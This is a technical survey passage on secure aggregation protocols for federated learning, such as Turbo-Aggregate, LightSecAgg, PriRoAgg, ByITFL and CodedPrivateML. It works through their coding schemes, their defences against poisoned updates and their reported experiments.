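A year before LightSecAgg, So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020) tried to speed up aggregation in *Turbo-Aggregate* by limiting which participants communicate with each other. The protocol randomly assigns participants to small groups arranged in a ring. Each group sends the next one masked updates and a running total of the updates from earlier groups.

Each participant adds a random mask from the server to its update, which hides the update from the other participants. It then sends a different version of the masked update to each member of the next group, adding random numbers that sum to 0 across the group. The average of these versions is the masked update. At the end of the ring, the server subtracts all its masks from the total.

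If a member of the next group drops out, the random numbers no longer cancel, so Turbo-Aggregate uses Lagrange interpolation to replace the missing values. Suppose the masked update is 5 modulo 11 and the next group has three members. With the random numbers 2, 4 and 5, the members receive 7, 9 and 10. The sender finds the polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes these values at 1, 2 and 3, and also sends the members the polynomial's values at 4, 5 and 6, which are 10, 9 and 7. If the member with the values at 3 and 6 drops out, four values remain, and any three of them determine the missing ones.

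Members add up the values they receive before passing them on. The sums still lie on a polynomial of the same degree, so the next group can replace a missing member's sums in the same way.

A group of n members holds 2n values, two each, of a polynomial that n values determine, so the protocol works as long as at least half of each group remains. For the same reason, it can't protect an update if half the members of a group collude. Giving each member more values lowers both thresholds. With three values each, a third of the group is enough to continue, but also enough to rebuild an update.

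A weaker coalition, consisting of the server and one participant, can learn partial sums. The server can remove its own masks from the running total that the participant receives, which reveals the sum of the updates from all groups up to the one two places before the participant's. An extended version by So and colleagues prevents this by having participants choose these masks themselves and share them within a second random set of groups, so that the server learns only sums of masks that don't match the running totals.

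So and colleagues tested Turbo-Aggregate with up to 200 cloud machines and artificial updates of 100,000 entries. They also tested a parallel version that combines the groups in a tree instead of one after another. The table shows the times for aggregation alone with 200 participants.

| Dropouts | SecAgg | Turbo-Aggregate | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.3 s | 26.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 30% | 110.5 s | 27.1 s | 3.8 s |
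| 50% | 160.3 s | 27.5 s | 4.0 s |

At a 50% dropout rate, Turbo-Aggregate was 5.8 times as fast as SecAgg, and its parallel version was 40 times as fast. When So and colleagues reduced the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second, the speedups shrank to 1.9 and 12.1 times because Turbo-Aggregate spends most of its time sending data.

The experiment made SecAgg's server do an especially large amount of work to handle dropouts. Participants left after uploading their masked updates, and the server rebuilt all their pairwise masks to take the updates out of the sum. It could have kept these updates and removed only their private masks. The server has to rebuild the pairwise masks only when participants leave after sharing their keys but before uploading. The LightSecAgg experiments also had participants leave after uploading.

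The experiment also favored Turbo-Aggregate because exactly the chosen fraction of each group dropped out, whereas real dropouts would be uneven. The group size So and colleagues used was log N, which is about eight for 200 participants if the logarithm has base 2. If each participant drops out with probability 0.3, a group of eight loses more than half its members with probability 5.8%. A single failed group breaks the chain, and the chance that at least one of 25 such groups fails is about 78%.

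So and colleagues' own proofs show that for large N, groups of size log N almost certainly fail at realistic dropout rates. Their guarantee uses larger groups. With 200 participants and 30% dropouts, each group would have about 61 members, and even more if nearly half the participants may collude. Every participant sends full-length vectors to everyone in the next group, so groups this large would probably remove much of the measured speedup. When So and colleagues later tested LightSecAgg, they left Turbo-Aggregate out of the comparison because its privacy guarantee is weaker than SecAgg's.

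### Sharing a mask compared with sharing the update

*Flamingo* (2023) points out that sharing the inputs, as FastSecAgg does, takes a lot of communication when the updates are long. Sharing masks, as LightSecAgg does, takes slightly more communication in total, but most of it can happen before training. The table compares the approximate amounts per participant for the two approaches when all N participants hold shares.

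| | Sharing the update | Sharing a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sent before training | Nothing | (N/K)·d |
| Stored during training | Nothing | (1 + N/K)·d |
| Sent after training | (N/K)·d + d/K | d + d/K |
| Shares received after training | (N/K)·d | None |

With N = 200 and K = 40, a participant that shares its update sends about five times the update's length after training, while one that shares a mask sends about one update's length. The difference is small when K is close to N. With few colluders and dropouts, K might be 0.8N, and sharing the update would then take only 25% more upload after training. But participants would still have to receive everyone's shares at that point, while with masks they would already have them.

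Sharing a short seed instead of the whole mask, as SecAgg and OPA do, avoids most of this traffic. LightSecAgg can't do the same with an ordinary pseudorandom generator, because the sum of two seeds doesn't expand into the sum of their masks. OPA's generator avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

Both approaches require participants to respond twice after training, first with their masked updates or shares, and then with totals. In between, everyone has to wait until the server knows whose updates to include. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) identifies such waiting as a common drawback of single-server protocols, since it can make them slow even when there is little to compute. In its protocol, as in DisAgg, participants who contribute updates can leave after sending a single message.

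Reusing the setup also saves time. Li, Lin and colleagues designed LERNA, a framework in which a fixed group of participants shares secrets once and uses them for many sums. Each aggregation then takes one less round of communication than in SecAgg and SecAgg+. LightSecAgg's shares can't be reused this way, because each aggregation uses up a mask.

Participants can use shares of an update to compute more than its sum with other updates, such as the squared norms and distances that help detect poisoned updates. In LightSecAgg, participants hold shares of a mask, which contain no information about the update, so they can only help remove the mask from the sum.

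With LCC, however, the server could turn shares of a mask into shares of the update. It would encode the masked update on a polynomial with zeros in place of the random blocks, and send each participant the polynomial's value at that participant's point. The participant would subtract its share of the mask from this value to get a valid share of the update, which the mask's random blocks would still protect against T colluders. But each participant would have to download (N/K)·d elements after training, as much as if everyone had shared their updates directly.

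## Limiting false shares and poisoned updates

Participants can compute on shares to measure how far apart the updates are, or how well each one agrees with a trusted reference. The server can then limit the influence of harmful updates without seeing them. But the participants may be dishonest too, so a protocol has to check the shares and the calculations as well as the updates.

### What LCC's decoder misses

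A dishonest participant can send inconsistent shares, which don't all lie on one polynomial of degree K + T − 1 or less. It can also return false results computed from good shares, or correctly share a harmful update. LCC's decoder is built to correct only the false results.

In the example modulo 11, five participants at the points 4 to 8 each add up their shares of two updates. The server can decode from three correct sums, and with five sums it can correct one false sum, so a single participant who misreports its sum does no harm. But suppose the participant who shares the second update, called its dealer, sends wrong shares to the participants at 4 and 5. Both report their sums honestly, but two of the five sums are wrong, and the server would need seven sums to correct them. The dealer could just as easily send wrong shares to every participant.

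If a dealer correctly shares a harmful update, all the sums still lie on a polynomial of the right degree, so the decoder detects no error. One such update can ruin a plain average. If 99 honest participants have the value 0.01 at some position, a single attacker can make the average −1 by submitting −100.99.

### Checking shares with commitments

To prove that its shares belong together, a dealer can publish commitments, short values that fix the blocks without openly revealing them. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, combine LCC with commitments whose size doesn't depend on the length of the update. A trusted party picks a secret number γ, publishes g, g^γ, g^(γ²) and so on, where g is an element of a suitable group, and then destroys γ. The commitment to a block with the entries x₁, x₂, x₃, … is

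g^(x₁ + x₂γ + x₃γ² + …),

which the dealer can compute from the published powers without knowing γ. It broadcasts one commitment for each of the K data blocks and T random blocks.

A share is a weighted sum of these blocks, with public weights. The recipient therefore raises each block's commitment to the power of that block's weight, multiplies the results, and checks that the product equals the commitment to the share it received.

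For example, let g = 2 and multiply modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are reduced modulo 11. The commitments to the blocks 4 and 7 and the random number 5 are 16, 13 and 9. The participant at 4 has the share 9 and the weights 1, 8 and 3. It accepts the share because 2⁹ and 16 × 13⁸ × 9³ both leave remainder 6. If the dealer had sent 10 instead, the participant would have rejected it, because 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 12.

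The check works only if everyone sees the same commitments and nobody knows γ, because a dealer who knew γ could find two different blocks with the same commitment. It must also be infeasible to recover an exponent from a power of g, which requires a large group. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) uses the same kind of commitment and requires p to be at least 2^(2κ) for κ bits of security. At the usual level of 128 bits, each element of a share takes 32 bytes, eight times as many as with a 32-bit prime.

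The commitments also hide an update less well than the shares do. They contain no randomness of their own, so anyone who guesses a whole block can compute its commitment and confirm the guess. This could matter for updates that are mostly zeros. The dealer could prevent it by appending one random element to each block, which would lengthen each share by one element.

### Checking shares without commitments

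Xia and colleagues want privacy that holds against unlimited computing power, so their protocol ByITFL uses a method from the original BGW paper instead. The dealer hides the secret in a two-variable polynomial S(x, y) and gives participant i two single-variable polynomials, S(x, α_i) and S(α_i, y). Any two participants i and j can then check their shares against each other, because both can compute S(α_i, α_j) and S(α_j, α_i).

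Suppose the secret is 7, T = 1 and S(x, y) = 7 + x + 3y + 2xy modulo 11. Participant 1 receives 10 + 3x and 8 + 5y, and participant 2 receives 2 + 5x and 9 + 7y. Participant 1 puts x = 2 into its first polynomial and gets 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Participant 2 puts y = 1 into its second polynomial and also gets 5. Both get 7 at the other point they share, x = 1 and y = 2. The shares of the secret are 8 and 9, the constant terms of the second polynomials, which lie on the line 7 + x.

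If two participants disagree, at least one of them or the dealer is lying, and the other participants help to settle the dispute. The method does not depend on a trusted party or a hard mathematical problem, but it works only if a large enough majority is honest, more than two thirds in the original BGW setting. It also requires a lot of communication, because each participant has to send on the order of N² elements for every element it shares.

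*LoByITFL* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by having a trusted party deal the shares before training. For each round, the trusted party gives participant i a random vector r and everyone else shares of r. Participant i later broadcasts its update minus r, and the others add this public vector to their shares of r. They then hold shares of the update that participant i could not have made inconsistent.

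The trusted party also protects the later calculations with authentication codes. Each share s comes with a tag

αs + β (modulo p),

where only the server knows α and β. The α is the same for all shares, while each has its own β, so tags can be added in the same way as shares. With α = 3, a share of 9 with β = 5 has the tag 10, and a share of 7 with β = 2 has the tag 1. A participant who adds them reports the share 5 and the tag 0. The server computes 3 × 5 + 5 + 2 = 22, which is also 0 modulo 11, and accepts the sum.

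To change a share without detection, a participant has to change its tag by α times as much. This requires guessing α, and the chance of success is about 1/p, which is negligible with the 137-bit prime needed for a million entries. Falsifying one entry is enough to do damage, and one correct guess of α would break every tag, although Xia and colleagues argue that a cheat would have to guess a separate β for each of the d entries. The greater risk is that the server reveals α to a dishonest participant, which Xia and colleagues assume doesn't happen.

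### Finding outliers from distances

Once the shares are valid, participants can use them to look for harmful updates. BREA, a 2020 protocol by So, Güler and Avestimehr, shares every update with Shamir's scheme. For each pair of updates, each participant computes the squared distance between its two shares. These results lie on a polynomial of degree 2T whose value at 0 is the squared distance between the updates themselves, so the server can decode that distance from 2T + 2A + 1 results.

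The server then applies multi-Krum. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the N − A − 2 nearest other updates, then averages only the m updates with the smallest totals. With N = 40 and A = 10, each total covers 28 neighbours. At most nine of a malicious update's neighbours are also malicious, so at least 19 are honest, and a malicious update far from the honest ones gets a large total. However, m must be less than N − 2A − 2, which is 18 here, so the server discards at least 13 of the 30 honest updates.

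The server also learns from the distances which participants have similar data. Hou and colleagues warn that a curious server might use the distances to reconstruct updates, which is easy if it can choose what some participants submit. Suppose a participant has the update (4, 7) and two accomplices of the server submit (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances are 65 and 58. Their difference, 7, is twice the first entry minus 1, so the server learns that the entry is 4. With each further accomplice, the server can learn another entry, or combination of entries, of every honest participant's update. BREA reveals even more because it doesn't re-randomise the decoded polynomials.

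Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues designed ByzSecAgg to reveal the distances and nothing else, and to shorten the shares by packing K blocks into each polynomial. The blocks are coefficients of the polynomial, not values at chosen points as in LCC. Each participant shares its update twice, with the blocks in opposite orders:

F(x) = X₁ + X₂x + … + X_K x^(K−1) + random terms from x^K upwards,

G(x) = X_K + X_{K−1}x + … + X₁x^(K−1) + random terms from x^K upwards.

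In the product F(x)G(x), the coefficient of x^(K−1) is the sum of each block's product with itself, which is the squared length of the whole update. The random terms have higher powers, so they don't affect it. For the blocks 4 and 7, the product of 4 + 7x + … and 7 + 4x + … contains the term (4 × 4 + 7 × 7)x, or 65x. The same calculation on the difference between two updates gives the squared distance between them. Participants add random masks whose x^(K−1) coefficient is 0, so the server learns only that coefficient of the product.

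The second round of sharing doubles the traffic and lets a coalition of T + j participants learn up to 2j combinations of the blocks instead of j. Computing squared distances on ordinary LCC shares would show the server a separate distance for each block, which Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues wanted to avoid. But participants could hide the separate distances by adding a mask whose values at the K data points are random numbers that sum to 0. The server would add the K masked distances to get the total, using the same number of results and only one sharing of the update.

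Packing greatly reduces communication, even with two rounds. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues consider an image model with 21.8 million parameters and 1,000 participants, of whom 100 may collude, 100 may be Byzantine and 200 may drop out. K can then be as large as 200, and by their formulas each participant sends about 220 million field elements per round, compared with 21.8 billion in BREA. At 32 bytes per element, 220 million elements still amount to 7 gigabytes.

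### Weighting updates by trust scores

ByITFL reveals no distances. It builds on FLTrust, an aggregation rule without privacy protection, in which the server compares every update with one that it has computed itself from a small trusted dataset. A round works as follows:

1. The server trains on its own data, scales its update to length 1 and publishes it as a reference. Every participant also scales its update to length 1, so nobody can gain influence by sending a large one.
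2. Participants round their updates and share them with LCC and two-variable polynomials.
3. Participants compute the squared length of each update from its shares and re-randomise the results. The server decodes the lengths and excludes anyone whose update is too long or too short.
4. Participants compute each update's dot product with the reference, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and apply a polynomial of degree τ to get a trust score.
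5. They compute the sum of the trust scores, Σ₁, and the sum of the updates multiplied by their scores, Σ₂, and re-randomise both.
6. They jointly generate a secret random number λ, multiply both sums by it and re-randomise again. The server decodes λΣ₁ and λΣ₂ and divides the second by the first. This cancels λ and gives the weighted average, without revealing the total trust score.
7. The server scales the average to the length of its own update, and reverses it if it points away from the reference.

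FLTrust uses ReLU for the trust score, so an update that points away from the reference gets a score of 0. The first version of ByITFL approximated ReLU with a polynomial of degree 6. The later version uses

h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014.

An update in exactly the reference direction scores 1.23, one at 60 degrees to it scores 0.31, and one at a right angle scores 0.01. An update in the opposite direction scores −0.08, and the negative score reverses it so that it points in the reference direction. This does not help an attacker, who could have submitted the reversed update directly and received a much higher score.

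The length check in step 3 needs more care than the experiments suggest. Xia and colleagues use a scale factor of q = 1,024 and allow the squared length to be off by 2%. Measured in rounding steps, random rounding adds about 1/6 to the expected square of a typical entry. Over a million entries, this adds up to about 167,000, or 16% of q², so honest participants would fail the check. A larger q would solve the problem but require a larger field.

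The number of participants follows from the degree of the calculation. The trust score has degree τ in the shares. Multiplying by the update adds 1 and multiplying by λ adds another, so the protocol requires

N ≥ 2A + (τ + 2)(K + T − 1) + S + 1.

With N = 40, A = 10, τ = 3 and no dropouts, K + T can be at most 4. Setting K = 1 lets ByITFL protect against three colluders, but every share is then as long as the update. Resharing after each multiplication would lower the degree to K + T − 1. The requirement would fall to 2A + 2(K + T − 1) + S + 1, which allows K + T = 10, but participants would have to exchange more messages.

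### Trust scores with more than one block

Xia and colleagues present ByITFL for any K, but as described it works only for K = 1. LCC evaluates a function on each block separately, while the trust score depends on the dot product of the whole update with the reference. Suppose K = 2 and the two blocks contribute 0.6 and −0.2 to the dot product. The total is 0.4, so the whole update should get a weight of h(0.4), or 0.21. If the weights are computed block by block, the first block gets 0.43 and the second gets about −0.005, which nearly removes the second block. The length check has the same problem, because only the whole update has length 1. Neither of Xia and colleagues' accounts of ByITFL includes a step that combines the blocks.

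If each block needs its own part of the reference, participants also have to put those parts on a polynomial of degree K − 1. The condition on N doesn't allow for this.

Resharing can repair the protocol. After computing the dot products on its shares, each participant would multiply its result by the sum of its Lagrange weights for β₁, …, β_K, then put this one number in every block of a new LCC sharing. When participants add the new shares, every block contains the full dot product, and they can apply h to it. The extra exchange is short because participants share single numbers instead of vectors.

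### What a trusted party saves

LoByITFL computes the same weighted average, but uses Beaver triples from the trusted party instead of resharing. The table compares the two protocols, omitting constant factors in the traffic. The figures in brackets are for N = 40, τ = 3, K = 1 and an update with a million entries.

| | ByITFL | LoByITFL |
|---|---|---|
| Elements per participant and round | (d/K)·N³ + N⁴ (64 billion) | (d/K + τ)·N (40 million) |
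| Elements at the server per round | (d/K)·N + N² (40 million) | (d/K + τ)·N² (1.6 billion) |
| Participants needed | 2A + (τ + 2)(K + T − 1) + S + 1 | A + K + T + S |

At 18 bytes each, 64 billion elements take up more than a terabyte, so ByITFL is impractical for models of this size. LoByITFL moves part of the burden to the server, which must help with every multiplication. It also needs fewer participants, because the authentication codes let the server discard false results instead of correcting them. With N = 40 and A = 10, K + T can be as high as 30.

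The trusted party is needed only once, but it must send each participant a lot of data. The random vectors and triples that Xia and colleagues list for one round come to about 5N·d/K elements per participant, and the tags double that. In the example this is 400 million elements, or 7.2 gigabytes per participant per round. To prepare a thousand rounds in advance, each participant would have to store 7.2 terabytes. Phones could not do this, although a few hospitals with their own servers might.

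### How well the trust scores resist attacks

Xia and colleagues tested the degree-3 trust score with 40 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, and a trusted dataset of 100 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent when all participants had similar data. For comparison, plain averaging without an attack reached 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 65.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

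| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | Fashion-MNIST, ByITFL | CIFAR-10, FLTrust | CIFAR-10, ByITFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on wrong labels | 87.6 | 88.5 | 60.4 | 53.1 |
| Min-Max | 86.5 | 88.7 | 56.3 | 65.6 |
| A little is enough | 66.4 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Attack designed for Krum | 86.8 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 62.7 |

In the Min-Max attack, the attackers send the most harmful update that is no further from the honest updates than the honest updates are from one another. In the "a little is enough" attack, they make changes small enough to stay within the normal variation between participants. This attack defeated both ByITFL and FLTrust on CIFAR-10, and it did more damage to ByITFL than to FLTrust on Fashion-MNIST.

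Accuracy was 62.7% without step 7 of the protocol but fell to 17.8% with it, perhaps because the server kept reversing sound averages or scaling up ones too weak to trust.

Neither FLTrust nor ByITFL stopped backdoor attacks, in which attackers train the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked on 99.9% of the attackers' test inputs with both methods. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 92.0% with FLTrust and 95.2% with ByITFL. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the trusted dataset must be uncorrupted and representative of the participants' data.

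Xia and colleagues tested the first version of ByITFL on handwritten digits, with 20 Byzantine participants out of 40, and found that its approximation of ReLU did about as well as FLTrust. With A = 20, the 2A term in the protocol's condition is already 40, so the protocol requires more than 40 participants. The test supports the scoring rule, but the protocol could not have applied that rule securely with only 40 participants.

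### Revealing only totals

PriRoAgg uses statistics about all the updates together instead of scoring each update against a reference. Hou and colleagues define aggregated privacy, which allows the server to learn only the sum of φ(x) over all updates x, for one chosen function φ. Choosing φ(x) = x gives ordinary secure aggregation, and they propose two other choices of φ.

To defend against backdoors, φ(x) consists of the update x and the sign of each of its entries. The server learns the sum of the updates and, for each entry, how many participants had a positive value. If the participants are too evenly divided, the server reverses the sign of the sum at that entry. When honest participants disagree, a few attackers can determine the sign of the sum, and the reversal then moves the model in the opposite direction from the one they wanted. The counts can still reveal individual participants'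 signs. If 12 of 40 participants collude with the server, they can subtract their own signs from the counts, and the server learns the signs of the other 28 wherever those all agree.

As printed, the rule never reverses the sum's sign. It keeps the sign if the larger side has at least T + 1 members, but with N = 40 and T = 12, the larger side always has at least 20 members and T + 1 is only 13. The rule makes sense if the larger side must instead outnumber the smaller by at least T + 1, which here takes 27 members. The strong backdoor results below suggest that the experiments used a rule like this.

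Against other poisoned updates, PriRoAgg approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It gives each update a weight of 1 divided by its length. Suppose three honest participants have the one-entry update 1 and an attacker submits −100. The plain average is −24.25, while the weighted average is

(1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.01),

or about 0.66. A very small update is more of a problem. If the attacker submits −0.001, its weight is 1,000 and the average shrinks to 0.002, which brings training almost to a halt. A minimum length in the formula for the weights would prevent this.

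### Proving that a calculation is correct

Participants compute their own signs or weights, so they must prove they did so correctly without revealing the result. Hou and colleagues adapt a type of proof from Prio, a system by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh for collecting private statistics. The proof works for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. Share holders can repeat the additions on their shares, so only the multiplications need proof.

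Suppose a participant has to prove that it multiplied 3 by 4 and 5 by 2. It finds the polynomial that takes the values 3 and 5, the first factors, at t = 1 and t = 2, which is 1 + 2t. The second factors, 4 and 2, give 6 − 2t. The product of the two polynomials is

6 + 10t − 4t²,

and its values at 1 and 2 are the correct results, 12 and 10. The participant shares the three coefficients of the product. The others then choose a random t and check on their shares that the product of the first two polynomials equals the third. At t = 4, for instance, both sides are −18.

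If the participant had lied about a result, the two sides would be different polynomials of degree at most 2, so they could agree for at most two values of t. With a large p, checking at a random t would almost certainly expose the lie. The final check needs only one multiplication of shared values, however many multiplications there are, and participants use a Beaver triple to do it. Because the same calculation applies to every entry of the update, PriRoAgg packs K of these proofs into each sharing.

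Hou and colleagues tested the two rules with 10 participants on Fashion-MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 30% of the participants were malicious, all had similar data, and training lasted 500 rounds. The next table gives the range of accuracies (%) over six poisoning attacks. EIFFeL is an earlier protocol that rejects updates above a certain length.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
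| No attack | 93.8 | 79.5 |
| No defence | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum, as in BREA and ByzSecAgg | 89.4–89.9 | 12.6–15.4 |
| EIFFeL with a length limit | 68.5–93.3 | 75.5–77.9 |
| PriRoAgg with the geometric median | 92.2–93.6 | 78.6–79.5 |

Multi-Krum's poor result on CIFAR-10 is surprising because one of the attacks only adds random noise, and the noisy updates should be easy to spot by their distance from the others. The choice of settings may partly explain the result.

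The sign rule cut a backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 94.4% without a defence to 0%, and lowered accuracy on normal images by only one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of two backdoors from about 62% to 13.1% and 12.4%. These results are much better than ByITFL's, but each rule was tested only against the kind of attack it was designed for, and a server has to choose a rule before it knows what the attackers will do.

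### Too few spare shares

The attackers in these experiments poisoned their updates but did not falsify shares or totals. The parameters left almost no protection against false shares or totals. Hou and colleagues set T = ⌈0.3N⌉ and K = ⌊0.7N⌋ − 1 to make the shares as short as possible. For N = 40, this gives T = 12 and K = 27, so the server needs 39 correct totals out of 40.

The code's distance is the smallest number of places in which two valid lists of totals can differ. Here it is N − K − T + 1 = 2, so the server can detect a single false total but not correct it. The distance is also 2 when N = 10, T = 3 and K = 6.

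Two dishonest participants can do more damage. They can change their totals so that all 40 still lie on a polynomial of degree 38, and they can work out the change without knowing anyone else's total. The server then decodes a wrong sum with no sign of an error. The geometric median, the sign rule and the proofs do not prevent this, because they apply to the updates that participants share at the start.

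The commitments don't help here, because participants use them only to check the shares dealers send. If a share fails the check, the recipient reports the dealer to the server. The server excludes anyone reported by more than T participants, and anyone who reports more than T others. If it excludes between one and T participants, it repeats the calculation without them, and if it excludes more, it aborts the round. But with only one spare total, the server can't decode after losing two participants. A dealer who sends a wrong share to only one participant also isn't excluded, even though that share makes the recipient's total wrong.

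With these parameters, PriRoAgg relies on share holders to report their totals honestly, even though its threat model includes 12 participants who may behave arbitrarily. Correcting 12 false totals by decoding alone would require K + T + 2A ≤ N, which would limit K to 4 and make the shares almost seven times as long.

It would be better for the server to use the commitments too. Multiplying everyone's commitments to a given block gives a commitment to that block of the sum, so the server could check each total of shared updates before decoding. False totals would then count as dropouts, and K could be as high as 16.

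### Sharing predictions instead of updates

Some projects train models of different designs, whose updates can't be added. In federated distillation, participants instead exchange their models' predictions, as scores for each possible class, and each model learns from the average. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses Analog LCC, the version with complex numbers, to share these scores. The scores usually contain far fewer numbers than an update, so the shares are smaller too.

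To keep out poisoned predictions, each participant combines its scores only with those of the participants most similar to it. It judges similarity from a hashed summary of each other participant's average scores for every class. Wen and colleagues assume that everyone computes this summary honestly, but an attacker who lies about it could choose which groups to join.

SVAFD also lets participants check the average returned by a server that may be malicious. Each participant signs the sum of the entries in each of its blocks. The server combines the signatures into a proof, and the participant who requested the average compares the average with the proof. But because the signatures cover these sums and not the individual entries, the proof confirms only that the entries of the average add up to the right total. A server could raise the score for one class, lower another by the same amount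 and still pass the check, and the models would learn from the altered scores.

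## Training a model on secret-shared data

In the protocols above, participants train on their own data and protect only the updates. They can instead secret-share the data once, before training starts, and compute gradients on the shares. Each share then mixes examples from the whole dataset, so any large enough set of results gives the gradient for all the data, even if some participants drop out. In ordinary federated learning, that round's update would omit the missing participants' examples.

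This approach works only if the gradient is a polynomial, which most models' gradients are not. It also makes collusion more harmful, because more than T colluders who pool their shares of the data learn about the training records themselves, not just about one update as they would from pooling shares of an update. They can do this for as long as they keep the shares.

### The gradient of linear regression

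Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of an example's features. Let X be a matrix with one row for each training example and one column for each of the d features, y the list of labels, and w the d weights. Training minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖Xw − y‖², whose gradient is

2Xᵀ(Xw − y) = 2XᵀXw − 2Xᵀy.

The term Xᵀy does not depend on w, so the server computes it once. If the server cuts X into K blocks of rows, the other term splits into

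XᵀXw = X₁ᵀX₁w + … + X_KᵀX_Kw.

Each part contains products of two entries from the same block, so it has degree 2 in the data if the participants know w. The recovery threshold is therefore 2(K + T − 1) + 1, or 2K − 1 without random blocks.

In the example modulo 11, the blocks 4 and 7 could be two training examples with one feature each. With w = 3, the correct result is (16 + 49) × 3 = 195, which is 8 modulo 11. The server earlier decoded both squares as 5, and (5 + 5) × 3 = 30 is also 8 modulo 11.

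The server needs only the sum of the parts, so LCC's optimality theorem does not apply. But Yu and colleagues prove that no scheme with linear encoding can recover the sum from fewer than K results. With fewer, some nonzero dataset would give the responding workers the same shares as a dataset of zeros. The server would then decode 0 for both, but XᵀX is 0 only if X is 0. LCC's threshold of 2K − 1 is therefore less than twice the minimum.

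### The experiment on forty cloud machines

In the forty-machine experiment mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues timed 100 training steps in each of three scenarios, using artificial datasets. The first two scenarios had 8,000 examples with 7,000 features, and the third had 160,000 examples with 500 features. In the second and third, they gave each machine a 5% chance of a half-second delay at every step.

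| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding (waits for 40 machines) | 24.4 s | 52.7 s | 42.0 s |
| Gradient coding (31) | 8.5 s | 16.8 s | 11.6 s |
| Two coded matrix–vector products (8 in each round) | 3.6 s | 5.6 s | 57.5 s |
| LCC (7) | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Speedup of LCC over no coding | 6.79 | 13.43 | 9.25 |

In gradient coding, machines store unencoded data and encode only the gradients they send back. Each machine processed as much data as with LCC, but the server had to wait for 31 results instead of 7.

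The artificial delays explain most of the largest speedup. All 40 machines are on time with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so without coding the server waits an extra half second in about 87 of 100 steps. These waits add up to roughly 44 of the 52.7 seconds. With LCC, the server would have to wait only if at least 34 machines were late at once.

The experiment shows how well LCC copes with slow machines, but not the overhead of privacy. Yu and colleagues used no random blocks and computed in floating point instead of a finite field. They also sent w to the machines openly, which a private system can't do because w depends on the data. With their K of 4 and protection against 10 colluders, the server would need 27 results if w were public. Encoding w too raises the degree to 3, so the server would need all 40.

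### One data owner

*CodedPrivateML* adds the missing privacy for a single data owner, such as a hospital that wants to train a model on rented machines. The owner acts as the server and secret-shares the dataset once and the current weights w in every step. To share the weights, it places w at all K data points of a second polynomial and random vectors at the other T points.

The model is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example belongs to one of two classes. It passes the weighted sum of the features through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is not a polynomial. The owner replaces the sigmoid with a polynomial of degree r that fits it closely. The gradient then has degree 2r + 1, which is 3 for the straight line used in the main experiments. That gradient has the same form as in linear regression, so these experiments provide little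 evidence about functions that a straight line approximates poorly.

The degree does not grow from one step to the next because the owner decodes every gradient. The owner converts the gradient to real numbers, updates the weights w, rounds them, and shares them using a fresh polynomial of degree K + T − 1. The rounding also keeps the numbers from growing. Decoding is safe here because the owner already knows the data.

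If r is 2 or more, the owner sends r independently rounded copies of w. Suppose a weight is 0.5 after scaling, so it rounds to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Squaring one copy gives 0.5 on average, although the correct square is 0.25. Multiplying two independent copies gives 1 in a quarter of cases and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.25.

The main test used 40 Amazon machines to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, with 12,396 examples and 1,568 features. The baseline was a BGW-style multi-round protocol. The table shows the time for 25 steps.

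| | BGW-style baseline | K = 13, T = 1 | K = 7, T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and sharing | 846 s | 51 s | 91 s |
| Communication | 50 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| Computation | 3,458 s | 67 s | 111 s |
| Total | 4,305 s | 126 s | 223 s |

The speedups over the baseline were 34.1 and 19.4 times. Accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.98% for ordinary logistic regression. With K = 13, each machine processed a thirteenth of the data, but computing time fell by a factor of 52. The rest of the reduction probably comes from avoiding the extra work the baseline does after each multiplication.

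The comparison favours LCC in one respect, because the baseline could protect the data against 19 colluders and the two LCC settings only against 1 or 7. Both LCC settings have a recovery threshold of 40, so the server had to wait for every machine. LCC would need a smaller K or T to tolerate slow machines as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

### Many data owners

If several hospitals want to train a model together, none of them may decode the gradient of the combined data. In 2020, So, Guler and Avestimehr, in *A Scalable Approach for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning*, solved this problem with a protocol called COPML, which has no server. It uses Shamir's scheme to hide everything that the owner could see in CodedPrivateML:

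1. Each participant shares its dataset with all the others using Shamir's scheme.
2. The participants jointly turn these shares into LCC shares of the combined dataset. Each ends up with one LCC share, which is 1/K as long as the dataset.
3. In each step, they do the same with the current weights, which they hold only as Shamir shares.
4. Each participant computes the gradient on its LCC shares and distributes the result with Shamir's scheme.
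5. The participants decode the gradient on these new shares, so each gets a Shamir share of the gradient. They use it to change their shares of the weights.

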